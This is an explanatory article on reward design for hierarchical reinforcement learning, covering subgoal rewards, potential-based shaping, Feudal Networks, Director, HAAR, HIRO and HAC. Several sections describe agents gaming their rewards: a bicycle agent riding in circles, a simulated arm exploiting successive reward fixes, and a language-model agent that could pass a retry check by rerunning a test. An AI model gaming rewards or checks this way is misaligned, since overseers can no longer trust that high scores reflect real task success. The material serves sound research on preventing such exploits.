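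A penalty for every step can also make failing score better than succeeding. Suppose a legged robot loses 1 point per step until it arrives, and the episode ends if it falls over. It loses 5 points if it arrives on the sixth step, but only 1 if it falls on the first. Kreidieh and colleagues guarded against this in a task where a two-legged robot dribbles a football. They kept the task reward positive, so that a robot that fell early would miss later rewards.

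The same precaution works for a subgoal reward, but if the reward is positive and the interval ends on arrival, the worker can earn more by stopping short. Suppose the robot starts six metres from its subgoal, moves one metre per step, and earns 10 minus its remaining distance at each step, for at most ten steps. If the interval ends on arrival, going straight there earns 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 45, while stopping a metre short and waiting out the remaining steps earns 80. If the interval always lasts ten steps, the robot that arrives earns 10 for each remaining step and finishes with 85, so arriving is best. The designer therefore has to choose the sign of the reward and the rule for ending an interval together.

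### Distance, and a subgoal behind a wall

HIRO rewards the worker with the negative distance to its subgoal, which gives it feedback at every step. This reward is still in use. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a simulated search-and-rescue drone whose manager sets a new goal every 30 steps.

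The formula fails when the route to the subgoal first leads away from it. Suppose the subgoal is 1 unit away on the other side of a wall, and the robot needs six steps to go round, which put it at distances of 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The robot loses 11 points in total by going round, but only 1 point per step by standing still.

| Goal interval | Standing still | Going round |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | −6 | −11 |
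| 10 steps | −10 | −11 |
| 11 steps | −11 | −11 |
| 12 steps | −12 | −11 |

Under this reward, the worker's best policy for any interval shorter than 11 steps is to stay where it is, even though six steps are enough to reach the subgoal. More training therefore won't help.

Discounting makes the problem worse, because the detour's losses come before its gains. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour increases the discounted return only if the interval lasts at least 25 steps, and with a factor of 0.88 it never does.

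A worker can avoid this trap if its objective includes rewards from after the interval ends. In Director, Hafner and colleagues have the worker estimate the rewards it would collect if its current goal never changed, so that it can learn to reach distant goals. This would also help at the wall. With Director's discount factor of 0.99 and a negative-distance reward, the worker's return would be −100 for standing still forever and about −10.8 for going around.

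Even then, the worker has to discover the way round, and every early step in the right direction lowers its reward. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) shows that a distance reward creates a *local optimum*, where no small change to the policy raises the reward, so the policy can get stuck. Its remedy is to run two attempts at the same goal, use the end point of the closer one as an estimate of the local optimum, and add a reward term for staying away from that point. In the wall example, if the robot ended up pressed against the wall, later attempts would be rewarded for staying away from it.

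The designer can also change how the system measures distance. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) computes the worker's reward in a learned subgoal space, which is meant to give low scores to subgoals that are nearby but hard to reach. If distance were the number of steps left to travel, the subgoal behind the wall would start 6 steps away, and going round would reduce the distance to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Over ten steps, the worker would lose 15 points by going round and 60 by standing still, the same as for a waypoint six metres down an open corridor. The difficulty then lies in learning the distances, and a learned space can collapse or drift.

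### Progress, and the bicycle that rode in circles

Instead of scoring where the worker is, a designer can score how much closer it has come. *HRL4IN* (2019) does this for robots with a mobile base and an arm. If $D_t$ is the distance to the subgoal at step $t$, the worker earns

$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Over an interval, the rewards sum to the starting distance minus the final one, because the intermediate distances cancel. Going round the wall earns −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, a total of 1, while standing still earns 0. Without discounting, going round is therefore best whenever the interval is long enough to complete it. An interval of six steps is enough, whereas the negative-distance reward needed twelve.

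The cancellation depends on penalising the worker whenever it moves away from the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap when it was heading towards the goal.

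Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this kind of exploitation. They assign every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and add to the ordinary reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the other way round. To see why, take the equation for the best Q-values and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. After a rearrangement, the result is the equation for the new problem, with

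$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an addition of any other form, except one that rescales the original reward, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment.

Klassen (2016) gives a small example in lecture slides. An agent moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per step. A designer adds 3 points for every step forward. Stepping forward and back then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point per lap, and because nothing limits the number of laps, the agent does better by never reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives each state a potential 3 points higher than the one before, a step back loses the 3 points that the step forward gained, and the agent loses 2 points per lap.

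A potential can also depend on how many subgoals the agent has completed. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to a goal. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining, based on how many flags the agent already had. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps and has five stages, each flag raises the potential by 8. Potentials like this one substantially reduced learning time.

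Neither the bicycle agent nor the agents in these experiments had a manager, and applying the theorem to a worker needs some care. Under the theorem, shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the worker already had, including a flawed one. If that reward is "the gripper is within five centimetres of the target", potential-based shaping will help the worker get there faster, but the worker can still earn the reward with an empty gripper.

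Potential-based shaping cannot replace the original reward. If the potential is the negative distance to the goal, the discounted sum of shaping rewards after $n$ steps is $D_0 - \gamma^n D_n$, where $D_t$ is the distance at step $t$. As $n$ grows, this sum approaches $D_0$ for any policy that keeps the worker within a bounded area, even if the worker stands still. The worker's preference for reaching the goal must therefore come from another reward or from a finite interval.

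Changing the subgoal raises a further problem. Suppose the robot has just reached one waypoint and the manager sets another 8 metres away. If the designer treats this as a fresh start, the robot can earn 8 points by covering the distance, though it lost none when the switch put it 8 metres from its goal. A worker that looks beyond the current interval would then have a reason to finish each subgoal as far as it can from the next one. *Dynamic Subgoal-based Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives the agent a separate potential-based reward for each subgoal in turn, so the designer has to decide how to score the switch.

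*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) avoids this problem by making the subgoal part of the state. A language model plans a series of subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how well a state fits the current subgoal. The potential is a multiple of that score. The potential changes when the subgoal does, so a robot given a new waypoint 8 metres away would lose 8 points and then earn them back by travelling there. The paper proves that even badly wrong scores leave the best policies for the task unchanged. Wrong scores could still slow learning, since the proof concerns only which policies are best.

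Designers usually add such a reward to speed up learning, but the gain isn't always large. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. The potential-based form was much less sensitive to the size of the added reward, though, so it needs less tuning.

### Directions and overshooting

A direction reward does not depend on distance. Feudal Networks (Vezhnevets et al.) uses a cosine reward, under which a worker with the goal "east" scores 1 for moving one centimetre due east and 0.95 for moving three metres east and one metre north. A worker trained only on this reward would do better by creeping in exactly the right direction than by moving farther but slightly off course. Feudal Networks also gives the worker a share of the task reward, so it has a reason to move faster.

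In Director, a goal is a target state, so the designers considered rewarding the worker with the cosine between its current state and the goal. They argue that this would encourage the worker to stay near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement is enough to point in any direction the manager may ask for next. For example, if the goal changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a worker at $(0.01, 0)$ can regain a perfect score by moving 0.014 units, while a worker that reached the first goal must travel 1.41 units to reach the second.

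Their *max-cosine* reward divides both vectors by the length of the longer one:

$$r = \frac{g}{m}\cdot\frac{s}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(\lVert g\rVert,\, \lVert s\rVert\big)$$

For the goal $(1,0)$, the candidate formulas give these scores:

| State reached | Cosine | Inner product | Negative distance | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.01,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| $(1,\ 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
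| $(5,\ 0)$ | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0.2 |
| $(1,\ 3)$ | 0.32 | 1 | −3 | 0.1 |

The inner product, $g \cdot s$, solves the problem at the origin but rewards overshooting. A worker that overshoots to $(5,0)$ receives five times as much reward as one that stops at the goal. Max-cosine gives the overshooting worker 0.2 and is highest at the goal.

Hafner and colleagues compared four versions of Director, with rewards based on max-cosine, the inner product, the inner product scaled by the length of the goal, and negative distance. Both inner-product versions encourage overshooting, yet they performed well across the tasks, as did max-cosine. Negative distance, which like max-cosine has its maximum at the goal, performed substantially worse. An obvious loophole in the reward therefore doesn't always reduce performance much. The comparison measured task success, so it doesn't show how often workers overshot.

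Hafner and colleagues suspect that negative distance did badly because it makes the worker match every coordinate of the goal, including irrelevant ones. With an inner product, the manager can set a coordinate to zero and the worker can ignore it, which is why $(1,3)$ scores the same as $(1,0)$ in the table. This explanation fits the plain inner product better than max-cosine, which ignores the extra coordinate only if the state vector isn't longer than the goal vector. The four versions did not include ordinary cosine, so the concern that it lets the worker stay near the origin is supported only by the designers' argument. *DHP* (2025), a later hierarchical planner, also trains its worker on max-cosine.

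### What the subgoal leaves out

Even a reward formula with its maximum in the right place measures only what the subgoal describes. Suppose the subgoal for a legged robot is a position six metres ahead, and the reward at each step is the negative distance to it. Walking there upright at one metre per step earns a total of −15 over ten steps. Leaping recklessly at two metres per step earns −4 − 2 − 0 = −6, but leaves the robot on its back at the waypoint. In the next interval the robot can't get up, so it earns −60 for a new waypoint six metres further on.

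Over the two intervals, walking loses 30 points and leaping loses 66. A worker that maximizes the total would walk, but many workers learn from the rewards of one interval at a time, and the leap scores better in the first interval. Unless such a worker also gets some credit for the condition in which it leaves the robot, it has no incentive to keep the next order possible.

The designer could add posture to the subgoal, but the manager would then have to choose a sensible posture every time. Dwiel and colleagues found that a single useless coordinate in the subgoal stopped a two-level agent from learning. A separate penalty for falling is simpler, but it covers only the accidents the designer thought of.

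The worker's reward should often ignore parts of the goal state. In *HRL4IN*, the manager decides whether to use the robot's base, its arm or both, and a mask removes the parts of the subgoal that don't apply from the distance. A robot that only needs to drive down a hallway doesn't have to hold its arm at a particular angle. Director's goals are complete states, but its worker learned to reach balloons in a maze even when the wall textures in the goal image didn't match the walls around it. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding masks in future work so that the manager could specify only what matters at the time. However, the manager can choose the wrong mask. If it leaves out the gripper while the robot is carrying a cup, the worker can drop the cup without losing any reward.

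A longer list of coordinates will not remove the problem entirely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They proved that when an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. So if a subgoal reward ranks policies differently from the designer's true reward, and neither is constant, some change of policy will raise the first and lower the second. The theorem doesn't show that a worker will find such a change during training, which is a question for experiments.

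### What workers have actually done

Experiments have demonstrated few of these loopholes. The bicycle agent clearly exploited its reward, but it had no manager. The case against negative distance in Director is inferred from an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time. The ablation showed that this reward trained a less useful worker, but not what that worker did instead. Director's problem at the origin is only a concern that its designers stated.

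The closest thing to direct observation in a manager–worker system comes from small student experiments in 2026. A HIRO-style system controlled a simulated arm that had to carry a cube to a target. At first, the reward always penalised the cube's distance from its subgoal, which punished the worker before it could touch the cube. The students then applied the penalty only while the arm was holding the cube. The arm learned to approach the cube without closing its gripper, because grasping would have started the penalty.

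Each later correction led to another shortcut. With a reward for bringing the gripper near the cube, the arm hovered just above it. With a reward for lifting, it raised the cube slightly and stopped. With a bonus for keeping still near the target, it stopped just inside the permitted distance. A potential-based bonus for grasping, which would be lost if the arm dropped the cube, removed any gain from grasping repeatedly, but the arm still rarely made contact. These observations come from one short task, without counts of how often each behaviour occurred. Some of the rewards also went to the manager. A single-level agent solved the task reliably, so the arm was capable of it.

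Recent work on systems built on language models mostly describes concerns about reward hacking and precautions against it. *HIPIF* (2026) trains a model to propose subgoals and carry them out. To reduce the risk of reward hacking, its rewards for individual steps only penalise clear errors. The paper also reports a common failure in which the model repeats an action and gets the same observation while pursuing a subgoal. This is not exploitation, since the model gains nothing by looping.

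*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), whose agent has no manager, warns of a behavior closer to cheating. Its reward checks that the agent repeatedly tried to fix and retry its work, and an agent could pass this check by running the same test command several times. The paper mentions commonly observed hacking strategies, which suggests that the designers had seen some of them, but it presents this one only as something an agent could do. The remedy is again a reward that can only subtract points.

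A reward made only of penalties prevents an agent from collecting points by repeating an approved action. It also encourages inaction, as with the arm that avoided grasping the cube. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) trains a manager and subpolicies to operate a computer, and penalises repeated actions, idle steps and early termination. These penalties show which shortcuts the designers expected, but they are weak evidence that any worker took them.

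The record of exploitation may be thin partly because researchers seldom take the measurements that would reveal it. Elashaal and colleagues list the distance between the worker's final state and its subgoal as a metric, but report only rewards, success rates, search coverage and numbers of steps. Their hierarchical agent succeeded in 40% of test episodes, compared with 30% for a single-level agent. In the other 60%, the drone may have reached badly chosen subgoals, missed good ones or exploited its reward, all of which count the same in the success rate.

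## Whether the worker should also receive the task reward

The robot that parks behind a wall earns a high subgoal reward but no task reward. A designer can make that shortcut less attractive by paying the worker partly for the task itself. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this in Feudal Networks, where the worker maximises

$$R + \alpha R^I$$

Here $R$ is the discounted sum of future task rewards, $R^I$ is the same sum for subgoal rewards, and $\alpha$ is a weight the designer chooses. With $\alpha = 0$, the worker learns from the task reward alone. As $\alpha$ grows, the task reward matters less relative to the subgoal reward, and the worker's training approaches the reward hiding of 1992.

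### The case for each choice

Dayan and Hinton hid the task reward so that workers could learn even from badly chosen subgoals. Workers also lose little by not seeing the task reward when it is rare, because a robot that has never delivered a parcel has no task reward to learn from. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning By Discovering Intrinsic Options* (2021), the manager picks an option every three steps and learns from the environment's reward, while the worker learns from a self-supervised reward that stays frequent even when the task reward is rare.

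A worker that never receives the task reward is also easier to reuse. In the two-door room, the extra reward for the right-hand door sent the worker the wrong way after the desk moved. A share of the task reward could misdirect it too, since the task reward also depends on where the desk is.

Training the worker on the task reward alone, as option-critic does, leaves no subgoal reward to exploit, but it doesn't specifically reward the worker for following the manager. Option-critic's options tended to degenerate, and Henaff and colleagues' NetHack hierarchy lost its advantage when every option received the task reward.

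A weighted sum of the task and subgoal rewards still rewards the worker frequently for following orders, but also lets it correct a poor order. Suppose each step of the delivery from the two-door room gives a task reward of $-1$, and each step inside the room also gives a subgoal reward of $-1$. If the subgoal reward has weight $\alpha$, the total is $-11 - 2\alpha$ through the left door and $-7 - 4\alpha$ through the right door, so the worker goes right if $\alpha$ is below 2.

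Adding the task reward works only if the worker's return includes the walk from the door to the desk. If the return stops at the doorway, the task rewards are −2 and −4, the same as the subgoal rewards, so the worker goes left however the two are weighted.

### When a designer wants disobedience

Suppose the manager sends the parcel robot down a corridor that ends at a locked door. The worker's camera shows the locked door and an open side passage. Going to the manager's waypoint earns a subgoal reward of 0.8 and no task reward. Taking the side passage earns a subgoal reward of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.5.

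| $\alpha$ | Total for obeying | Total for ignoring the manager | The worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Ignore |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Ignore |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Obey |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Obey |

The worker obeys only if $0.8\alpha > 0.5 + 0.2\alpha$, which requires $\alpha$ to be above about 0.83. In general, the threshold is the task reward that the worker gives up by obeying, divided by the subgoal reward it gains, so it depends on the units of the two rewards. Making every task reward ten times larger would raise the threshold to 8.3. Vezhnevets and colleagues clipped each task reward in their Atari games to between −1 and 1, which keeps the scales comparable but makes a large reward count no more than a small one.

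The designer wants the worker to disobey the manager when the worker can see a locked door that the manager didn't know about. In Feudal Networks, unlike in the 1992 design, the manager can also learn from a successful detour.

The same four numbers can arise when the designer wants the worker to obey. Suppose the waypoint is a charger, and the 0.5 comes from delivering one parcel now and then running out of power with several parcels undelivered. A worker with $\alpha = 0.5$ ignores the manager in both cases, because the rewards it counts are identical. The designer also wants obedience if the waypoint serves a purpose that the task reward leaves out, such as keeping the robot away from a room where people are sleeping, or if other managers rely on the worker to go where they send it.

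A short-sighted worker is especially likely to skip the charger. In most of the Atari experiments, the Feudal Networks worker had a discount factor of 0.95, while the manager's was 0.95 or 0.99. When the manager's is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value for the manager but 0.6% for the worker. Sharing the task reward lets such a worker deviate from the manager's goals to collect a nearby reward, but gives it almost no incentive to wait for a distant one.

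### Evidence from Feudal Networks and Director

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a purely feudal version of their agent, whose worker learned from the subgoal reward alone. It did better than the other altered versions they tested but worse than the full system. A worker could therefore learn useful behavior from the manager's goals alone, but adding the task reward improved performance.

They also varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with the learning rate and exploration setting fixed, and plotted the scores after 200 million training steps. Scores in Gravitar and Amidar were clearly higher at higher values of $\alpha$, while the best value in other games was sometimes below 1. The researchers describe Gravitar and Amidar as needing long-term reasoning, so it makes sense that a short-sighted worker did better there when it followed the manager closely. The best weight for those two games may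 be above 1, the largest value tested.

The bias-free projection in Feudal Networks makes the goal affect the worker's actions, but the worker needn't follow the goal. If the intrinsic reward's weight $\alpha$ is low, the worker could learn to treat "east" as a cue for whatever movement earns the most task reward.

Two smaller pieces of evidence also favour sharing the task reward with the worker. In their grid of rooms, Manenti and Iannelli added the task reward, multiplied by a weight $\zeta$, to the worker's subgoal reward. Learning converged faster with some task reward than with none. Their convergence proof covers such mixtures because it allows any bounded reward for the worker. *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also trains its worker on a mixture, citing better performance.

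Director's standard worker, by contrast, receives only the subgoal reward, because Hafner and colleagues wanted to show that the manager could steer it without help from the task reward. They also trained a second version on both returns, with a weight of 1.0 for the subgoal and 0.5 for the task. This is equivalent to $\alpha = 2$, so the worker in the corridor example would pursue the subgoal. Director divides each kind of return by a running estimate of its standard deviation before adding them, so the weights depend less on the units of the task reward.

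The standard version of Director learned successfully across Atari games, robot control from images, a survival game and three-dimensional mazes. Hafner and colleagues found that also giving the worker the task reward mattered less than they had expected, but it closed the remaining performance gap to DreamerV2, the single-level agent whose code Director builds on. On 55 Atari games, the version with both rewards had a higher median score, relative to human players, than DreamerV2.

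Giving the worker the task reward is meant to help with details that the manager's goals are too coarse to specify. In a walking task, for example, the manager sets a forward-leaning pose over a shifting floor pattern as the goal, and the worker has to work out the leg movements. With a reward for walking well, the worker can learn which of several ways to reach that pose is best.

Hafner and colleagues also object to sharing the task reward with the worker. They argue that earlier systems' need to do so makes the manager's benefit questionable, since the worker might be solving the task by itself. The purely feudal ablation of Feudal Networks partly addresses this objection, because its worker learned useful behaviour from the manager's goals alone. It doesn't show how much the manager contributed once the worker had both rewards.

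The objection also applies to Director's second version. These standard tasks mostly need little long-term reasoning, and DreamerV2 already does well on them, so a Director worker that ignored its goals and learned from the task reward might match DreamerV2. Director's success in the ant mazes is better evidence that the manager helps, because the worker there never received the task reward. When the worker shares the task reward, a high score alone doesn't show that the subgoals have any effect, and a separate test is needed.

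Klissarov and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet thoroughly examined the trade-offs between the two rewards. They also point to constrained optimisation as an alternative to a fixed weight. For example, the designer could require a minimum level of one reward and let training adjust the weight until the agent meets it.

### Counting what comes after the subgoal

A fixed weight could not separate the locked door from the charger because it ignored the robot's prospects after the interval. Adding an estimate of those prospects to the worker's return can fix this. Suppose the robot can expect a further 0.9 of task reward after charging, but only 0.1 if it delivers one parcel and runs out of power. In the locked-door case, suppose it can expect 0.2 from the door and 0.4 from the side passage. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the totals are:

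| Where the waypoint is | Obey | Ignore the manager |
|---|---|---|
| At a charger | 0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| At a locked door | 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0 |

Each sum includes the task reward during the interval, the expected reward afterwards and half the subgoal reward. The worker now goes to the charger but avoids the locked door.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define subtasks in a similar way. While an option runs, it collects the task reward. When it stops after $K$ steps, it also receives the estimated value $\hat v$ of its final state and a bonus $b$ for reaching the subgoal:

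$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,j-1}R_j + \gamma^{K-1}\big(\hat v(S_K) + b(S_K)\big)$$

Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

Their example has two rooms joined by a hallway, with a goal worth 1 point in the second room. The agent loses 1 point for every step it takes in an area between the start and the hallway. An option trained only to reach the hallway quickly goes straight through this area. The reward-respecting option goes around it, along the route that earns the best possible return, about 0.843.

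The planner then received accurate models of the options and of the single moves. Compared with planning with single moves alone, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, and adding the shortest-path option made it slower. The shortest-path option wasted computation, but every version eventually found the best policy.

The size of the bonus matters for the same reason as $\alpha$. If a detour takes ten steps and a shortcut takes six, three of which carry a 1-point penalty, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the shortcut is better once the bonus for stopping exceeds about 80. Above that size, arriving four steps later reduces the discounted bonus by more than the penalties would.

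### HAAR: the manager's advantage as the worker's reward

A designer can replace the subgoal reward with one based on how much the worker improves the manager's expected return. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a version of this idea called HAAR, in which the manager chooses from a set of skills.

1. An existing skill-discovery method trains six varied skills before the main task begins.
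2. The manager observes the state $s_t$ and picks a skill, which the worker follows for $k$ steps.
3. The algorithm adds up the task reward $r^h$ from those steps and estimates the manager's advantage:

$$A_h = r^h + \gamma_h V_h(s_{t+k}) - V_h(s_t)$$

4. The worker earns $A_h / k$ at each of the $k$ steps.
5. The manager learns from the task reward and the worker from its share of the advantage, using the same batch of experience.
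6. As training continues, $k$ shrinks, from 100 steps to 10 in the tasks with the ant robot. Long skills help the agent explore at first, and shorter ones later give the manager finer control.

Suppose the manager values the parcel robot's position by the lift at 0.60, a useful corridor at 0.70 and a locked door at 0.50. Ignoring discounting, HAAR gives the worker 0.01 per step for a ten-step trip to the corridor and −0.01 per step for a ten-step trip to the locked door. HAAR therefore reverses reward hiding, and its worker would also gain reward if it took a wrong turn and happened to reach a position the manager values more highly.

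Over an episode, the manager's value estimates cancel, except for the starting value. If the robot passes through states worth 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and then delivers the parcel for a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. Their sum, 0.40, is the task reward minus the starting value. If the robot breaks down instead of delivering, the last advantage is −0.80 and the sum is −0.60. A worker that raises its total reward must therefore raise the task reward too. The value estimates act like the potentials in Ng and colleagues' theorem, so driving back and forth adds no reward.

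Li and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that improving either level's objective improves the whole system. The proof assumes that each update improves that level's objective, that one level stays fixed while the other changes, and that both discount factors are close to 1 and $k$ isn't too large. HAAR breaks the second condition by updating both levels from the same batch. In the ant maze, this was about twice as fast as alternating between them and didn't reduce performance.

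The manager's values must also be informative before they can guide the worker. With a rare task reward and untrained skills, the agent would seldom reach the goal, and the advantages would be mostly noise. HAAR therefore starts from pre-trained skills, and Li and colleagues report that the choice of initial skills dramatically affects performance.

HAAR learned faster and reached better results than a method that used the same initial skills without adapting them. This held in two mazes, one for the ant and one for a swimming robot, and in a task where the ant collects food and avoids bombs. In the swimmer's maze, HAAR's success rate was almost 100% after fewer than 200 rounds of training. A single-level agent almost never solved either maze. HIRO did no better in the ant maze, but the researchers had removed the map coordinates that its distance reward needs. The comparison therefore shows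 that HAAR works without coordinates, but it doesn't show whether HAAR would beat HIRO when they are available.

The adapted skills also transferred. Reusing the worker from the original maze made learning significantly faster in a mirrored maze and a spiral one, and reusing the manager as well helped further. This is surprising because the worker's reward came from one particular task. The skills probably transferred because the worker sensed only its own body and couldn't see the walls or the goal, so it could learn to turn or walk forward but not to follow a particular route. HAAR gives up reward hiding but keeps a form of information hiding, which also makes it hard for the worker to solve the task without the manager.

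### What later work changed

HAAR pays the same amount for every step in an interval. If the robot drives well for nine steps and bumps into a wall on the tenth, all ten steps earn the same reward. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *HAVEN*, which applies the idea to teams of agents, identify this as a credit assignment problem. They add the task reward from each step back in:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \frac{A_h}{k}$$

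The task reward and the advantage are in the same units, so the designer doesn't have to rescale either one. The advantage already includes the task reward, so the formula counts it twice. Ignoring discounting, the total over an episode is twice the task reward minus the starting value. The best policies therefore stay the same, but the worker gets better information about which steps mattered.

Xu and colleagues removed each term in turn on two battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Removing either one made the agents significantly worse, but which mattered more depended on the battle. In one, workers with only the advantage reward did far worse than any other version. In the other, workers with only the task reward did poorly, and the researchers attribute this to the loss of long-term guidance. HAVEN needs no pre-trained skills, but its intervals last only three steps, and performance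 fell as they grew longer.

The manager's value estimates also guide workers in systems built on language models. *ArCHer* (2024) trains its lower level against the upper level's value function, so only the upper level needs to learn from the environment directly. *HiPER* (2026) trains the worker on the rewards received during each subgoal plus the manager's value estimate at the start of the next subgoal.

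## Training a manager to set subgoals the worker can reach

Even a worker with a well-designed reward can't reach every subgoal, so its manager has to learn which ones the worker can reach. The task reward is a poor guide to this, because after a failed delivery it doesn't distinguish a useless waypoint from a good one that the worker missed.

Old experience can also mislead the manager. Many hierarchical systems are *off-policy*. They store past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from each entry many times, so they need less new experience. But each entry in the manager's buffer records the result of an order given to the worker as it was then. Suppose the parcel robot was told early in training to go "six metres east", moved at 0.2 metres per step and was only two metres east after ten steps. The worker has since improved and now covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step.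 The same order would now take it 3.9 metres in ten steps, so the stored entry is out of date. This is the non-stationarity that complicated the convergence proofs for feudal learning.

A designer could discard old experience, but the manager would then need much more new experience. The designer could also train the worker first and then freeze it. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) still calls non-stationarity a core challenge of training both levels together, and notes that many modern methods train them separately.

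Nachum and colleagues trained the simulated ant's worker on random goals for two million steps, froze it and then trained the manager. This beat their own method, HIRO, in Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs. It did worse than HIRO on harder navigation tasks. Those tasks need different movements at different stages, and a frozen worker can't learn new movements when the ant reaches a new stage.

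### HIRO changes the stored order

HIRO keeps old entries but replaces the subgoal in each one. It looks for the subgoal that would make the current worker take the recorded actions:

$$\tilde g_t = \arg\min_{g_t} \sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, g_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action, $\mu(s_i, g_i)$ is the action the current worker would choose in the same state, and $g_i$ is the subgoal restated as the agent moves. HIRO tries only ten candidate subgoals: the original, the change in state that the agent actually achieved, and eight random subgoals near that change.

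In the robot's old entry, every recorded action is a speed of 0.2 metres per step. Three candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate subgoal | Current worker's speed at the first and last recorded states | Total squared error | Where the current worker would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres east | 0.60 and 0.42 | 0.99 | 3.9 metres east |
| 3 metres east | 0.30 and 0.12 | 0.03 | 2.0 metres east |
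| 2 metres east | 0.20 and 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.3 metres east |

HIRO would choose the subgoal "three metres east". The corrected entry pairs that subgoal with a final position two metres east, which is almost exactly where the current worker would end up if given it. HIRO has to repeat the search as the worker changes.

Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original subgoal and weighting each entry by how likely the current worker is to repeat the recorded actions. This method is correct on average but very noisy, because each weight is a product of one ratio per step. Over ten actions, an entry counts 9.3 times if the current worker is 1.25 times as likely as the old one to take each action, but only 0.11 times if it is 0.8 times as likely.

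With relabelling, HIRO's best policies succeeded 99% of the time in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall, averaged over ten runs. In Ant Push, the ant must walk around a block and push it out of the way. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and walk across. Training without relabelling worked quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic assumes a perfect worker

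Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), presented in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Konidaris and colleagues, 2019), replaces the subgoal with the state that the agent reached. HAC would change the robot's order to "two metres east", which is the right order for a perfect worker, although the current worker would stop at 1.3 metres. The new order stays right for a perfect worker however much the current one changes, so the manager can learn a sensible sequence of waypoints while the worker is still learning to drive.

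The manager's reward in HAC is 0 if the agent reaches the task's goal and −1 otherwise. The reward can't depend on the route the worker took, because a perfect worker might have taken a different one.

Every relabelled subgoal is one that the agent reached within the interval, so the manager gets no evidence that a subgoal such as "forty metres east" is out of reach. When Levy and colleagues trained managers only on relabelled entries, the managers learned to set unreachable subgoals and gave them high Q-values.

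HAC therefore tests 30% of subgoals. During a test, the worker follows its policy without the random variation it uses to explore. If the worker misses the subgoal, HAC gives the manager an additional entry with the original subgoal and a penalty equal to the number of steps allowed. Later rewards don't count toward this entry. HAC keeps every Q-value between this penalty and 0, so a failed test gives the lowest possible value.

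The two methods turn the robot's entry into the following:

| Version of the entry | Subgoal | Manager's reward | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first stored | 6 metres east | 0 | 2 metres east |
| HIRO | 3 metres east | 0 | 2 metres east |
| HAC | 2 metres east | −1 | 2 metres east |
| HAC's additional entry after a failed test | 6 metres east | −10 | 2 metres east |

A perfect worker could drive six metres in ten steps, so the manager shouldn't give up on that subgoal altogether. At other times the robot may happen to end up six metres east, which produces relabelled entries for the same subgoal. If those entries alone would give a value of −3, and a fifth of all the subgoal's entries are failed tests, its value settles near −4.4. The manager then prefers a route the worker can already follow, but will still use the harder subgoal if the alternatives are worse.

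HAC also relabels goals at both levels by storing copies of entries in which a state the agent reached replaces the goal. This gives each level some successes to learn from. In all of Levy and colleagues' tasks, three-level agents did better than two-level agents, which did better than single-level agents.

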